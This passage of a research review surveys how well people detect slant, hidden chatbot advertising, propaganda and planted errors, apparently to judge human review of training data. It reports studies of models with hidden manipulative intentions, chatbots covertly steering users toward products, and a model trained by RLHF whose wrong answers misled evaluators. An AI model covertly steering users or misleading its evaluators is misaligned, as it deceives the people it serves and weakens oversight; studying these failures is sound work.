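Some of them may have overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them and answered no because they did not regard disclosed advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants registered the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot argued. A later step in the experiment fits that interpretation. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers explained the sponsorship. The share who kept the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled condition and by 5.2 points in each of the other two persuasion conditions, so even people who had been shown labels throughout apparently learned something from the explanation.

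The labelled condition cannot show how much a warning improves people's ability to detect bias. No group received a warning and then saw neutral descriptions, so the rise from 22.3% to 39.9% could come from sharper detection, a greater willingness to say yes, or both. The high share of correctly marked books does not distinguish between these explanations, because the labels showed participants which books to mark. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled and subtle conditions about two weeks after the others, with newly recruited participants.

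### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

A reader can notice a product without realising that it is an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 people that their study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants then used the chatbot, built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. For some, the chatbot worked relevant products into its answers. For others, it also showed a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement.

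The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation on average. In the four groups that saw advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the product links for references. Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none, though each group had only about 30 people. In the labelled groups, about half of participants said they had not noticed the "Sponsored" link.

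A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the Parkova app in the parking answer. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants did become suspicious. One complained that the chatbot had put a plug for the design tool Canva into a cover letter, where it made no sense. Another asked whether the chatbot was a "spokesbot" after it had mentioned the same brand three times. A reviewer could still catch the misplaced plug, but she wouldn't notice the repetition if each answer went to a different person.

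Preference comparisons create a further problem, because both answers may contain the same advertisement. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The questions mentioned the advertisement, so the study did not test whether annotators would notice it. Across 18,576 judgments on six questions, annotators tended to prefer the placements that made the advertisement less visible. A model trained on such preferences could learn to put advertising where readers are least likely to notice it, even if every annotator answered honestly.

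### Writing assistants with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began a separate line of experiments on political steering with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media for some participants and critical of it for others.

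Afterwards, participants said whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% disagreed when the assistant had argued for their own view, and 30% disagreed when it had argued against their view. Even in the second group, more than half thought the suggestions were balanced. Independent judges rated 86% of the assistant's complete-sentence suggestions as supporting its assigned side.

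A sentence saying that social media helps people stay in touch is not objectionable by itself. The imbalance became visible only over a series of suggestions, which makes this a small-scale version of a slanted dataset. Participants saw the whole series, one suggestion at a time, and most still judged it balanced.

The difference between 10% and 30% may overstate how well opponents detect slant. No group had a balanced assistant for comparison, so we can't rule out that some participants might have called any opposing argument unbalanced. That would be the same shift in cutoff that Pfänder and Altay found for headlines. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed beforehand, when the assistant had already influenced some answers. Whatever the cause, reviewers who agree with a dataset's slant would probably flag less of it.

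The suggestions also changed people's opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had been shown suggestions praising social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended the design to more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

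The same suggestions had less influence when participants read them as static text. This is mildly reassuring for reviewers who only read and rate, but those who correct or extend a model's draft are in much the same position as the writers in these experiments.

### Why warnings did not protect the writers

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman worked on both this study and the 2023 one.

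This finding is about whether the suggestions influenced participants, not whether participants noticed the slant. Someone could heed the warning, recognise that the suggestions were one-sided and still find some of the arguments persuasive, so the result does not show that warned reviewers would fail to flag slanted examples. It does raise the possibility that reading a lot of slanted text gradually changes a reviewer's sense of what is balanced, despite a warning.

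In a task with clear right answers, warning people that an AI system could err barely reduced how often they followed its bad advice, but it did reduce the error they carried over to a later phase. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice about one type of pattern. In the first phase of one experiment, participants misclassified 32% of those patterns if they had been warned, 35% if they had not, and 4% if they had no AI advice. A second phase tested how much of the error they had taken on, and the rates were 15%, 24% and 6% respectively.

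### Reviewing a draft of one's own opinion

Participants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) did something close to data review, unlike ordinary shoppers or writers. They read a model's draft, corrected it and chose between two texts. They were also well placed to judge the draft, since it was supposed to express their own opinion.

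In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version of each paragraph, working from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The writers were told to edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred the model's version, including any edits they had made, in 63.0% of cases and their own paragraph in 15.7%.

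More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the versions produced with AI made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. The AI versions also seemed clearer and much more informative, as the writers had wanted.

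In a follow-up study with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice about such changes before editing and again before choosing. One version warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the draft or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the writers' preference is unlikely to be explained by ignorance of these changes. But the notices did not point to any particular sentence, and someone can know that models tend to exaggerate without seeing where a paragraph does so.

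These results are not clear evidence of a simple failure of detection, because nobody told the models to distort anything or asked the writers whether they had noticed a change. The shift toward extremity was also an average over thousands of paragraphs, each read by about ten people. A 4.5-point difference in a single paragraph might be invisible even to a careful reviewer, although it would be substantial across a whole dataset.

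In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues generated several drafts for each writer and used trained models to select the one that best preserved the writer's position. This cut the shift toward extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the selected drafts sounded less confident and less clear. Preference data from people like these writers would therefore favour the more distorted text.

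### How much better a paid reviewer might do

Payment alone is unlikely to distinguish reviewers from the people in these studies, because Salvi, Tang, Jakesch, Röttger and their colleagues all recruited paid participants through Prolific, where researchers also hire people to label text. A reviewer's task would be different. She would judge the text while it was in front of her, whereas the shoppers answered from memory. Her project might also let her search for information, which Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to do.

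Readers seem to recognise slant and persuasion much better when they are asked about them directly. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, judges from the same platform as the writers labelled whether sentences presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.76). Crowdworkers could therefore identify the side a sentence took, but most of the writers who received such sentences as suggestions called them balanced. In Salvi and colleagues' study, two of the researchers applied a codebook of persuasion techniques to 75 book descriptions and reached an average kappa of 0.87. In both studies, the readers were looking for features that someone had already defined, which is easier than spotting an unexpected agenda.

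A general instruction to watch for bias would probably help less. The shoppers under open persuasion were reluctant to report bias, so an instruction could make them report it more often without making them better at telling persuasion from neutral description. With a d' of about 0.5 and no reluctance, they would report bias in roughly 60% of the steered conversations and 40% of the neutral ones. That would look like a large improvement on 22.3% to anyone who counted only the steered conversations.

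None of the experiments tested reviewers whose job is to find slanted examples. The labelled condition comes closest to testing an alerted reader, but its participants were there to choose a book. The warnings about writing assistants failed, but those experiments measured people's attitudes. The notices in Röttger and colleagues' study concern whether people accept or correct a draft, which is part of a reviewer's job, but those writers were judging whether the text expressed their own views and weren't responsible for a dataset.

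In some respects, the shoppers had an easier task than a reviewer would. Every persuasion session contained steering, and under open persuasion the models were allowed to be blatant. The shoppers could also compare the warm, detailed description of a sponsored book with four shorter, less enthusiastic ones on the same screen. A reviewer reading a training example that recommends a single book would have no other descriptions for comparison.

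## How far trained annotators agree on propaganda and slant

Trained annotators with a codebook can usually recognise an article full of blatant propaganda. They are much less consistent at finding the phrases that slant a text or naming the technique a phrase uses. Unlike the shoppers and writers in the previous experiments, these annotators had no task other than spotting slant.

Real news doesn't come with correct labels for slant, so most of this research reports how often annotators agree with each other. Agreement can be high even when all the annotators overlook the same things. Low agreement is more informative, because if a passage has a right label and two annotators label it differently, at least one of them is wrong.

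### Marking propaganda phrase by phrase

Much of the later research builds on the codebook that Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues published in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). It defines 18 techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). Annotators read 451 news articles, marking every passage that used one of these techniques and naming the technique. The researchers judged the task unsuited to crowdsourcing because the 18 techniques take a long time to understand and memorise, so they hired professional annotators.

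Two annotators marked each article independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every mark and settle a final version. Before these discussions, the two teams had gamma agreement scores of 0.30 and 0.34 on which passages contained propaganda, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Da San Martino and colleagues considered these scores low, even though they note that gamma is a pessimistic measure.

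Each annotator agreed better with the final version, with gamma between 0.42 and 0.76. But each had helped to write that version, so two new annotators might not agree as well with each other.

The annotators disagreed mainly because one of them had overlooked something. In the first stage, they marked 11,122 instances of propaganda that their partners did not mark. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of these, or 53%. These made up about four-fifths of the 7,485 instances in the final version, so most of the propaganda that the teams eventually recognised had at first been missed by one of the two professionals.

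The final version doesn't show how many instances both annotators missed, but the number can be roughly estimated. If both found the remaining 1,564 instances, were equally good, and missed instances independently, then each caught about 35% of all the instances in the articles, and about 43% were missed by both. The share missed by both would be lower if the researchers counted overlapping marks as separate finds, and higher if some instances were hard for everyone.

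Da San Martino and colleagues also limited the codebook to techniques that an annotator can judge from the text alone. They left out card stacking, the selective use of facts that favour one side, because recognising it requires outside sources. Of the four slanted parking answers, only the one with loaded wording clearly fits the codebook. Annotators who applied it perfectly could still pass the answer that omitted the supporters' case.

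The task does not look much easier in later projects. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) combines Arabic and English news and social media posts, labelled for 23 techniques. At least two annotators labelled each text, and experts settled the differences. Gamma agreement between the individual annotators' labels and the final labels was 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English, within the range Da San Martino and colleagues found for the same kind of comparison.

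ProBel counts a text as propagandistic if it contains at least one marked technique. A reviewer who followed that rule could pass a slanted example by missing a single phrase.

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, recruited nine annotators with different political views to mark 20 propaganda techniques in Indian news. The annotators practised, compared their marks and helped refine the guidelines until their agreement was satisfactory. The overlap between their marks then had an average F1 of 0.63, where 1 means identical marks. This figure comes from only 20 articles with 46 marked passages, and the researchers deliberately included ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary articles may be higher.

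### Judging whole articles

Annotators agree much more closely when they only have to say whether a whole article is propaganda. For *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had Llama 3.1 write propagandistic and neutral news articles. One annotator judged 200 of them, and two others judged 100 each. The first annotator's kappas with the other two were 0.85 and 0.81.

The two kinds of article differed sharply. The propaganda prompt included instructions to take an extreme viewpoint, use a passionate and urgent tone, and leave out opposing views, while the prompt for neutral articles included instructions to cover the subject evenly and avoid loaded language. Someone planting slanted training examples would presumably avoid such obvious slant.

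The same annotators also marked six techniques, and Jose and colleagues compared their counts of each technique in each article. Agreement was good on appeals to fear (0.78 and 0.77) and fairly good on loaded language (0.77 and 0.66). Agreement on "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility) was only 0.46 and 0.30, even though annotators could match on the count without marking the same sentences. Asking whether a candidate is ready to be mayor may be fair scrutiny or an insinuation, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

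Articles by people were harder to classify. Jose and colleagues' annotators had previously labelled 500 real news articles, after training on a separate set. Their first independent labels gave kappas of 0.62 and 0.60. After they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles, the kappas rose to 0.87 and 0.84. A data project that collects one round of independent labels should expect results closer to the first pair.

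The table separates independent work from scores that followed discussion. Kappa and gamma are different measures, so comparisons between studies are only rough.

| Study | What annotators judged | Independent annotators | After discussion, or against the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and colleagues | Whether a machine-written article was propaganda | kappa 0.81 and 0.85 | not reported |
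| Jose and colleagues | Whether a human-written article was propaganda | kappa 0.60 and 0.62 | kappa 0.84 and 0.87 |
| Jose and colleagues | How often "doubt" appeared in an article | kappa 0.30 and 0.46 | not reported |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Which passages were propaganda | gamma 0.30 and 0.34 | gamma 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Which passages, and which technique | gamma 0.24 and 0.28 | gamma 0.39 to 0.74 |
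| Kmainasi and colleagues | Which passages were propaganda | not reported | gamma 0.54 and 0.55 |

Long articles give annotators many chances to notice propaganda. The final version of Da San Martino and colleagues' corpus has nearly 17 instances of propaganda per article, and the articles average 914 words. An annotator with a one-in-three chance of spotting each instance would spot at least one of 17 more than 99% of the time, if the chances were independent. The same annotator would find a single slanted phrase in a short training answer only a third of the time. Good results on whole articles may therefore be a poor guide to how well annotators would do on short examples.

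Propaganda outlets also tend to have a recognisable style. In *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) mixed 48 articles from websites that spread pro-Russian or anti-Western propaganda with 47 from French newspapers, and hid the web addresses. Six annotators applied 11 labels, such as "exaggeration", "vague" and "propaganda". Every label except "satirical" clearly distinguished the two groups, and no annotator called a newspaper article fake news. However, the annotators included the experiment's designers, who knew what kinds of article they had mixed.

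The annotators agreed less about the propaganda articles than about the newspaper ones. They used the label "propaganda" most often alongside "fake news", "pejorative" and "exaggeration", which suggests that they relied partly on tone. A calm article with the same purpose might have been harder to recognise.

Annotators sometimes agree well on shorter texts. In *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), ten annotators labelled posts in several languages, and pairs of them reached average kappas of 0.81 for bias and 0.70 for propaganda. They only had to label each post as a whole, not mark the words responsible. They also worked as one team, so a shared outlook may explain some of the agreement.

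### Trained annotators and crowdworkers on the same sentences

Training makes people label biased wording more consistently and less often. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, had eight trained annotators label 1,700 news sentences that crowdworkers had already labelled for an earlier dataset, *MBIC* (2021). Both groups looked for bias in word choice, not bias by omission.

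The trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the crowdworkers. By majority vote, they called 44% of the sentences biased, while the crowdworkers called 60% biased. The crowdworkers also labeled more than twice as many words as biased, 3,283 against 1,530.

These figures do not show which group was right, because there is no answer key. The crowdworkers may have raised more false alarms, or the trained annotators may have missed more slant. The difference looks partly like response bias, with the trained annotators more reluctant to flag. A project that replaced crowdworkers with experts might therefore get fewer flags without catching more slanted examples.

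The annotators whom Spinde and colleagues call experts were master's students in subjects such as data science and psychology. To qualify, they needed at least six months of experience with media bias and had to have learned to tell biased wording from merely polarising language. They received detailed guidelines and, for the first three weeks, met weekly to explain their decisions. The researchers discarded one annotator's work based on these discussions. Any of these factors, including the discarding, may explain the higher agreement, so the study does not show how much expertise alone contributed.

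Spinde (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias*, concluded that crowdworkers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. Trained annotators struggled too, reaching an agreement (alpha) of only 0.39. This was still higher than in earlier datasets, some of which had agreement near zero.

The work was also slow. Spinde and colleagues paid annotators €15 an hour, and each labelled about 40 sentences in that time, so five labels for one sentence cost nearly €1.90.

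### Whether annotators miss slant they agree with

Several research teams suspect that annotators overlook slant that suits their own politics. In preliminary experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that an average annotator was unlikely to label a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if it matched her beliefs. They gave no figures, but this finding was one of their reasons for using professional annotators.

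People can also see slant that is not there. For *In Plain Sight*, Fan and colleagues (2019) collected reports of the same 100 events from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Their annotators sometimes mistook the mention of a policy they disliked for negative bias. A liberal might think an article was attacking a politician when it mentioned his support for an anti-abortion law. To settle such cases, the annotators checked the other two outlets' reports of the same event. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant background.

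The hostile media effect is the tendency to see coverage as biased against one's own side. According to *EVINCE* (2024), Budak and colleagues (2016) found that Republican annotators often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, whereas Democrats saw the same coverage as neutral. This disagreement alone cannot show whether Republicans imagined some of the bias, Democrats missed some, or both.

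Annotators' beliefs about a text's source also affect how they read it. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) describes work by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who found that annotators were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they thought it came from a left-wing party. A data project can reduce this error by hiding where an example came from, though annotators can still see which side the example takes.

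The evidence is mixed. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), participants gave biased articles much the same ratings whether or not the bias matched their own views. However, the researchers had not chosen articles about strongly ideological issues, so participants may have had little reason to take sides.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter et al., 2026) is the best direct test. It has an answer key, and it measures how well people tell biased from neutral wording separately from how readily they flag wording as biased. The 214 American participants read a short explanation of biased wording, with examples. They then rated nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, most of them with a visual aid such as highlighting. Finally, they read six statements about abortion without an aid and clicked on every word they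 thought was biased.

Three researchers prepared the key by marking the words independently, with an agreement of alpha = 0.47, and then discussing the doubtful cases. Participants found 32% of the words in the key, and 76% of the words they clicked were in it. The average d' was 1.08. Participants who had never had a visual aid found 25% of the words in the key. Even these rates may be slightly high, because the researchers excluded 12 people who clicked on no words but later rated statements as biased.

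Compared with moderates, both liberals and conservatives were worse at finding biased words in statements that matched their politics. Judging from the reported confidence intervals, the difference was nearly 0.3 in d' for each group. But moderates apparently did better on statements that matched their own views, by nearly 0.2. If so, the drop for partisans was only about 0.1, which is small compared with the average d' of 1.08.

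Compared with moderates, liberals also rated statements from their own side as somewhat more biased, even though they found fewer of the biased words. A reviewer might therefore sense that an example she agrees with is slanted but be unable to say where. If the project requires reviewers to mark the fault, she might let the example through.

This experiment is closer to data review than most news studies are, because its statements were only 40 to 70 words long, about the length of a short training answer. But each participant marked only two statements from each side of politics, all on one subject, and relatively few participants were conservative. The key also reflects the judgment of three researchers, who have their own political views.

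Reviewers probably miss some slant because they agree with it, but the measured loss in detection is modest. Pfänder and Altay found no such loss for headlines, only a change in how readily people doubted them.

### Telling annotators what to look for

People can identify even unusual kinds of manipulation when someone defines the target and the examples are clear. Srivastav and colleagues built hidden intentions into model answers and had three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, check a sample. For each of the ten categories, the researchers received the definition and judged 40 answers without knowing which half contained the intention.

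The annotators' agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.47 for unsafe code to 0.97 for made-up consensus. Depending on the category, the majority verdict was right for 87.5% to 100% of the answers. Kappa was 0.83 for both commercial and political manipulation, and the majority was right 95% of the time on commercial manipulation and every time on political manipulation.

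These are among the best results for people in any study of slant, but the task was easy. The slant was overt, with one model promoting Mercedes in its answers about cars and another promoting right-wing extremist views in its answers about immigration. The annotators also knew which category to look for, which a reviewer usually wouldn't. Srivastav and colleagues found that language models acting as judges became unreliable under more open-ended conditions, but they did not test people under those conditions.

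Reviewers of preference data compare two answers, which may make some kinds of slant easier to see. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked annotators which of two texts used more persuasive language, and how much more. Across 2,697 pairs, three sets of annotations had an alpha of 0.61. That is good agreement for a subjective quality, though persuasive language is not necessarily misleading.

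Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) found in *Differential Bias* that one-sidedness is harder to compare. They built short texts from four arguments each, on subjects such as tidal energy and the death penalty, and varied how many arguments were for and against. Crowdworkers saw two texts on the same subject side by side and decided which was more biased, or whether they were equally biased. Because the researchers had counted the arguments, this is one of the few experiments with an answer key for missing arguments.

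Without a hint, workers were right 38% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. Workers were right only about half the time even on the most extreme pairs, where one text gave arguments for only one side and the other was perfectly balanced.

Accuracy rose to 55% when workers first had to say which text contained more arguments for the proposal and which contained more against it. It reached 64% when they labelled each argument as for or against and saw the labels in colour. The extra questions directed their attention to the balance of arguments without teaching them anything new about the subjects.

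A separate group first received an explanation of why balance matters and took a test in labelling arguments. These workers were right 74% of the time when they labelled every argument, and 58% of the time when they later had no hints. The comparison with 38% probably overstates the benefit of instruction, because the test screened out people who could not label arguments and the group had already practised on easier questions.

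The workers' written reasons help to explain why they did poorly without hints, since "biased" could mean something different to each of them. Some looked at emotional tone, others at whether a text seemed factual or persuasive. One chose a text because it was about "megawatts and energy and anchors and cables" and the other text was easier to read.

A codebook for the parking answers would therefore need to state that leaving out one side's case is a fault, and preferably have reviewers list the arguments on each side before giving a verdict. Reviewers could still mislabel which side an argument supports, as Palomino and colleagues' workers did about a third of the time.

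## Reviewers tested with planted errors

In some experiments, researchers plant faults in finished work and ask people to check it. This is closer to data review than anything in the previous sections, and the researchers can measure the true catch rate because they know where every fault is. Crowdworkers in these studies caught most faults that they could find by comparing two things on a screen, but missed most of those that required applying a rule. Experts checking work in their own field often found only about a third of the faults.

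### Checking an AI system's suggestions

Beck and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 American crowdworkers. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

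Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain. Participants had a short tutorial, and the rules for what counted as a correct value stayed at the bottom of every screen. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four had a wrong suggestion while three had a right one.

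Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, and about 77% of those in which the suggested value appeared in the table but belonged to a different year or scope. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

Participants also struggled with a correct suggestion about BlackBerry. To recognise it as correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, and 79% rejected it. Only 31% rejected the wrong value in the other table that required understanding.

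The published figures imply a hit rate of about 67% and a false alarm rate of about 33% across all seven tables, for a d' of about 0.9. Without the two difficult tables, the hit rate is about 79%, the false alarm rate about 10% and d' about 2.1, roughly twice the d' for readers judging machine-made news in *Interrupting the Chain*. Two tables are too few to show how badly people do on conceptual errors in general, but including them roughly halves the overall d'.

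The participants could also see the source, which data reviewers often cannot, so the 82% catch rate is relevant only to projects that show reviewers the source beside the example.

### Suspicion, bonuses and extra work

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of the correct suggestions. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

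Sceptics may have done better partly because most of the suggestions were wrong. With four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. In a dataset where nearly every example is clean, the same suspicion could make a reviewer less accurate. Sceptics may be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, or they may just have a lower cutoff for flagging. The reported results are not enough to tell which.

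The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views of AI. Beck and colleagues consider the first group typical of the American crowdworkers a project would recruit without screening. They also warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they check its output themselves.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The task paid £1.95, and half of the participants could earn another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Or participants may already have been trying hard but lacked the knowledge to do better, such as how companies count Scope 2 emissions.

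The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value each time. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. The requirement therefore mostly changed how willing participants were to reject suggestions, rather than how well they could tell wrong values from correct ones.

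This effect could be much larger for slanted examples, because rebalancing a one-sided answer takes far longer than typing a number. A reviewer who must rewrite whatever she rejects has a reason to accept a mildly slanted answer. The experts who wrote answers grounded in Islamic traditions worked under a similar rule. Beck and colleagues recommend having different people review answers and correct them.

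Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong did not become noticeably more careful than those whose first three were all right. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. In the statistical model, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Wrong answers with persuasive arguments

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Evaluators judged a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Their error rate rose from 42.9% before the training to 58.5% after it, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They rejected 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% after it. With a second training method, the share fell from 53% to 30%. For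 computer programs, which evaluators could run and test, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that for more than 85% of the questions, the model saw too little of the passage during training to work out the answer. The system that scored its answers had not seen the passages, so it could reward an answer for being convincing but not for being correct. When they corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

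They did not repeat the study with people. Their criticism is about how the model became misleading, and it does not undermine the finding that evaluators accepted most of its wrong answers. The evaluators were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Every evaluator had this incentive, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

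### Journal reviewers

Peer reviewers for scientific journals are experts whose job is to find faults. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method that the researchers had inserted. On average, they reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). Training some of the reviewers between papers had little effect.

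The number of errors each reviewer found varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical review of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the first paper's average of 2.58, so some reviewers must have found hardly any and others five or more.

Reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Fair assignment is among the first things people learn about clinical trials, so most reviewers who missed the flaw probably knew the rule and did not apply it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

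A newer summary, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), similarly reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted. The best AI reviewing systems now do better, catching about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026).

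These figures may understate what the human reviewers noticed, because a reviewer advising an editor has little reason to list a third serious flaw after finding two. Data review is easier in one respect, since a single fault is enough to reject an example. But a short training answer may give a reviewer only one chance to find a fault, while a paper with nine errors gives many, as the long propaganda articles did.

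Reviewers of the same paper also tend to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On average, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised. These points were not planted errors, so some may have been matters of taste. But the low overlap suggests that extra reviewers add a good deal if the project keeps objections raised by only one person. If five reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of catching a fault, at least one of them would catch it 82% of the time, but a majority vote would usually reject the objection. Acting on every objection raised by a single reviewer would also mean dealing with that reviewer's false alarms.

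An experiment by Emerson and colleagues (2010) shows that a paper's conclusion can affect how closely experts check the rest. The 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedic journals, each received one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers found more errors in the version that showed no difference. They gave the methods higher marks in the positive version and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

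This may be the experiment on experts most relevant to slant. Both versions had the same faults, and the two groups were presumably equally skilled on average. A data reviewer could likewise read an answer less critically when it reaches the kind of conclusion she expects or welcomes, although a positive trial result is not the same as a political opinion she agrees with.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

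Experts can also abandon a correct judgment when a machine suggests a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

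The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still misled even the most experienced group more than half of the time. The task involved images, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the rates do not transfer directly to checking text.

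NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions shown to one of the two groups. The physicians who received these suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors. About 70% of participants in the two groups chose to consult ChatGPT, even after taking the course.

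The other study followed ordinary work at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, which tried out AI-written summaries of patients' stays on 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Nobody planted these errors, so there is no catch rate, but the junior doctors evidently left in mistakes that senior colleagues could see.

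Reviewers also miss many alterations and omissions in medical texts. Warned participants in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 125 of 348 AI-altered doctors' notes (35.9%), and only 45.1% of the notes they flagged had been altered. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier study in which physicians working without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. It adds that the studies with higher human catch rates used easier tasks.

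None of these studies compared a fluent error with a clumsy version of the same error, so they don't show whether fluency caused these results. It may have contributed, since a confident, well-written error sounds like something an expert would say. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly.

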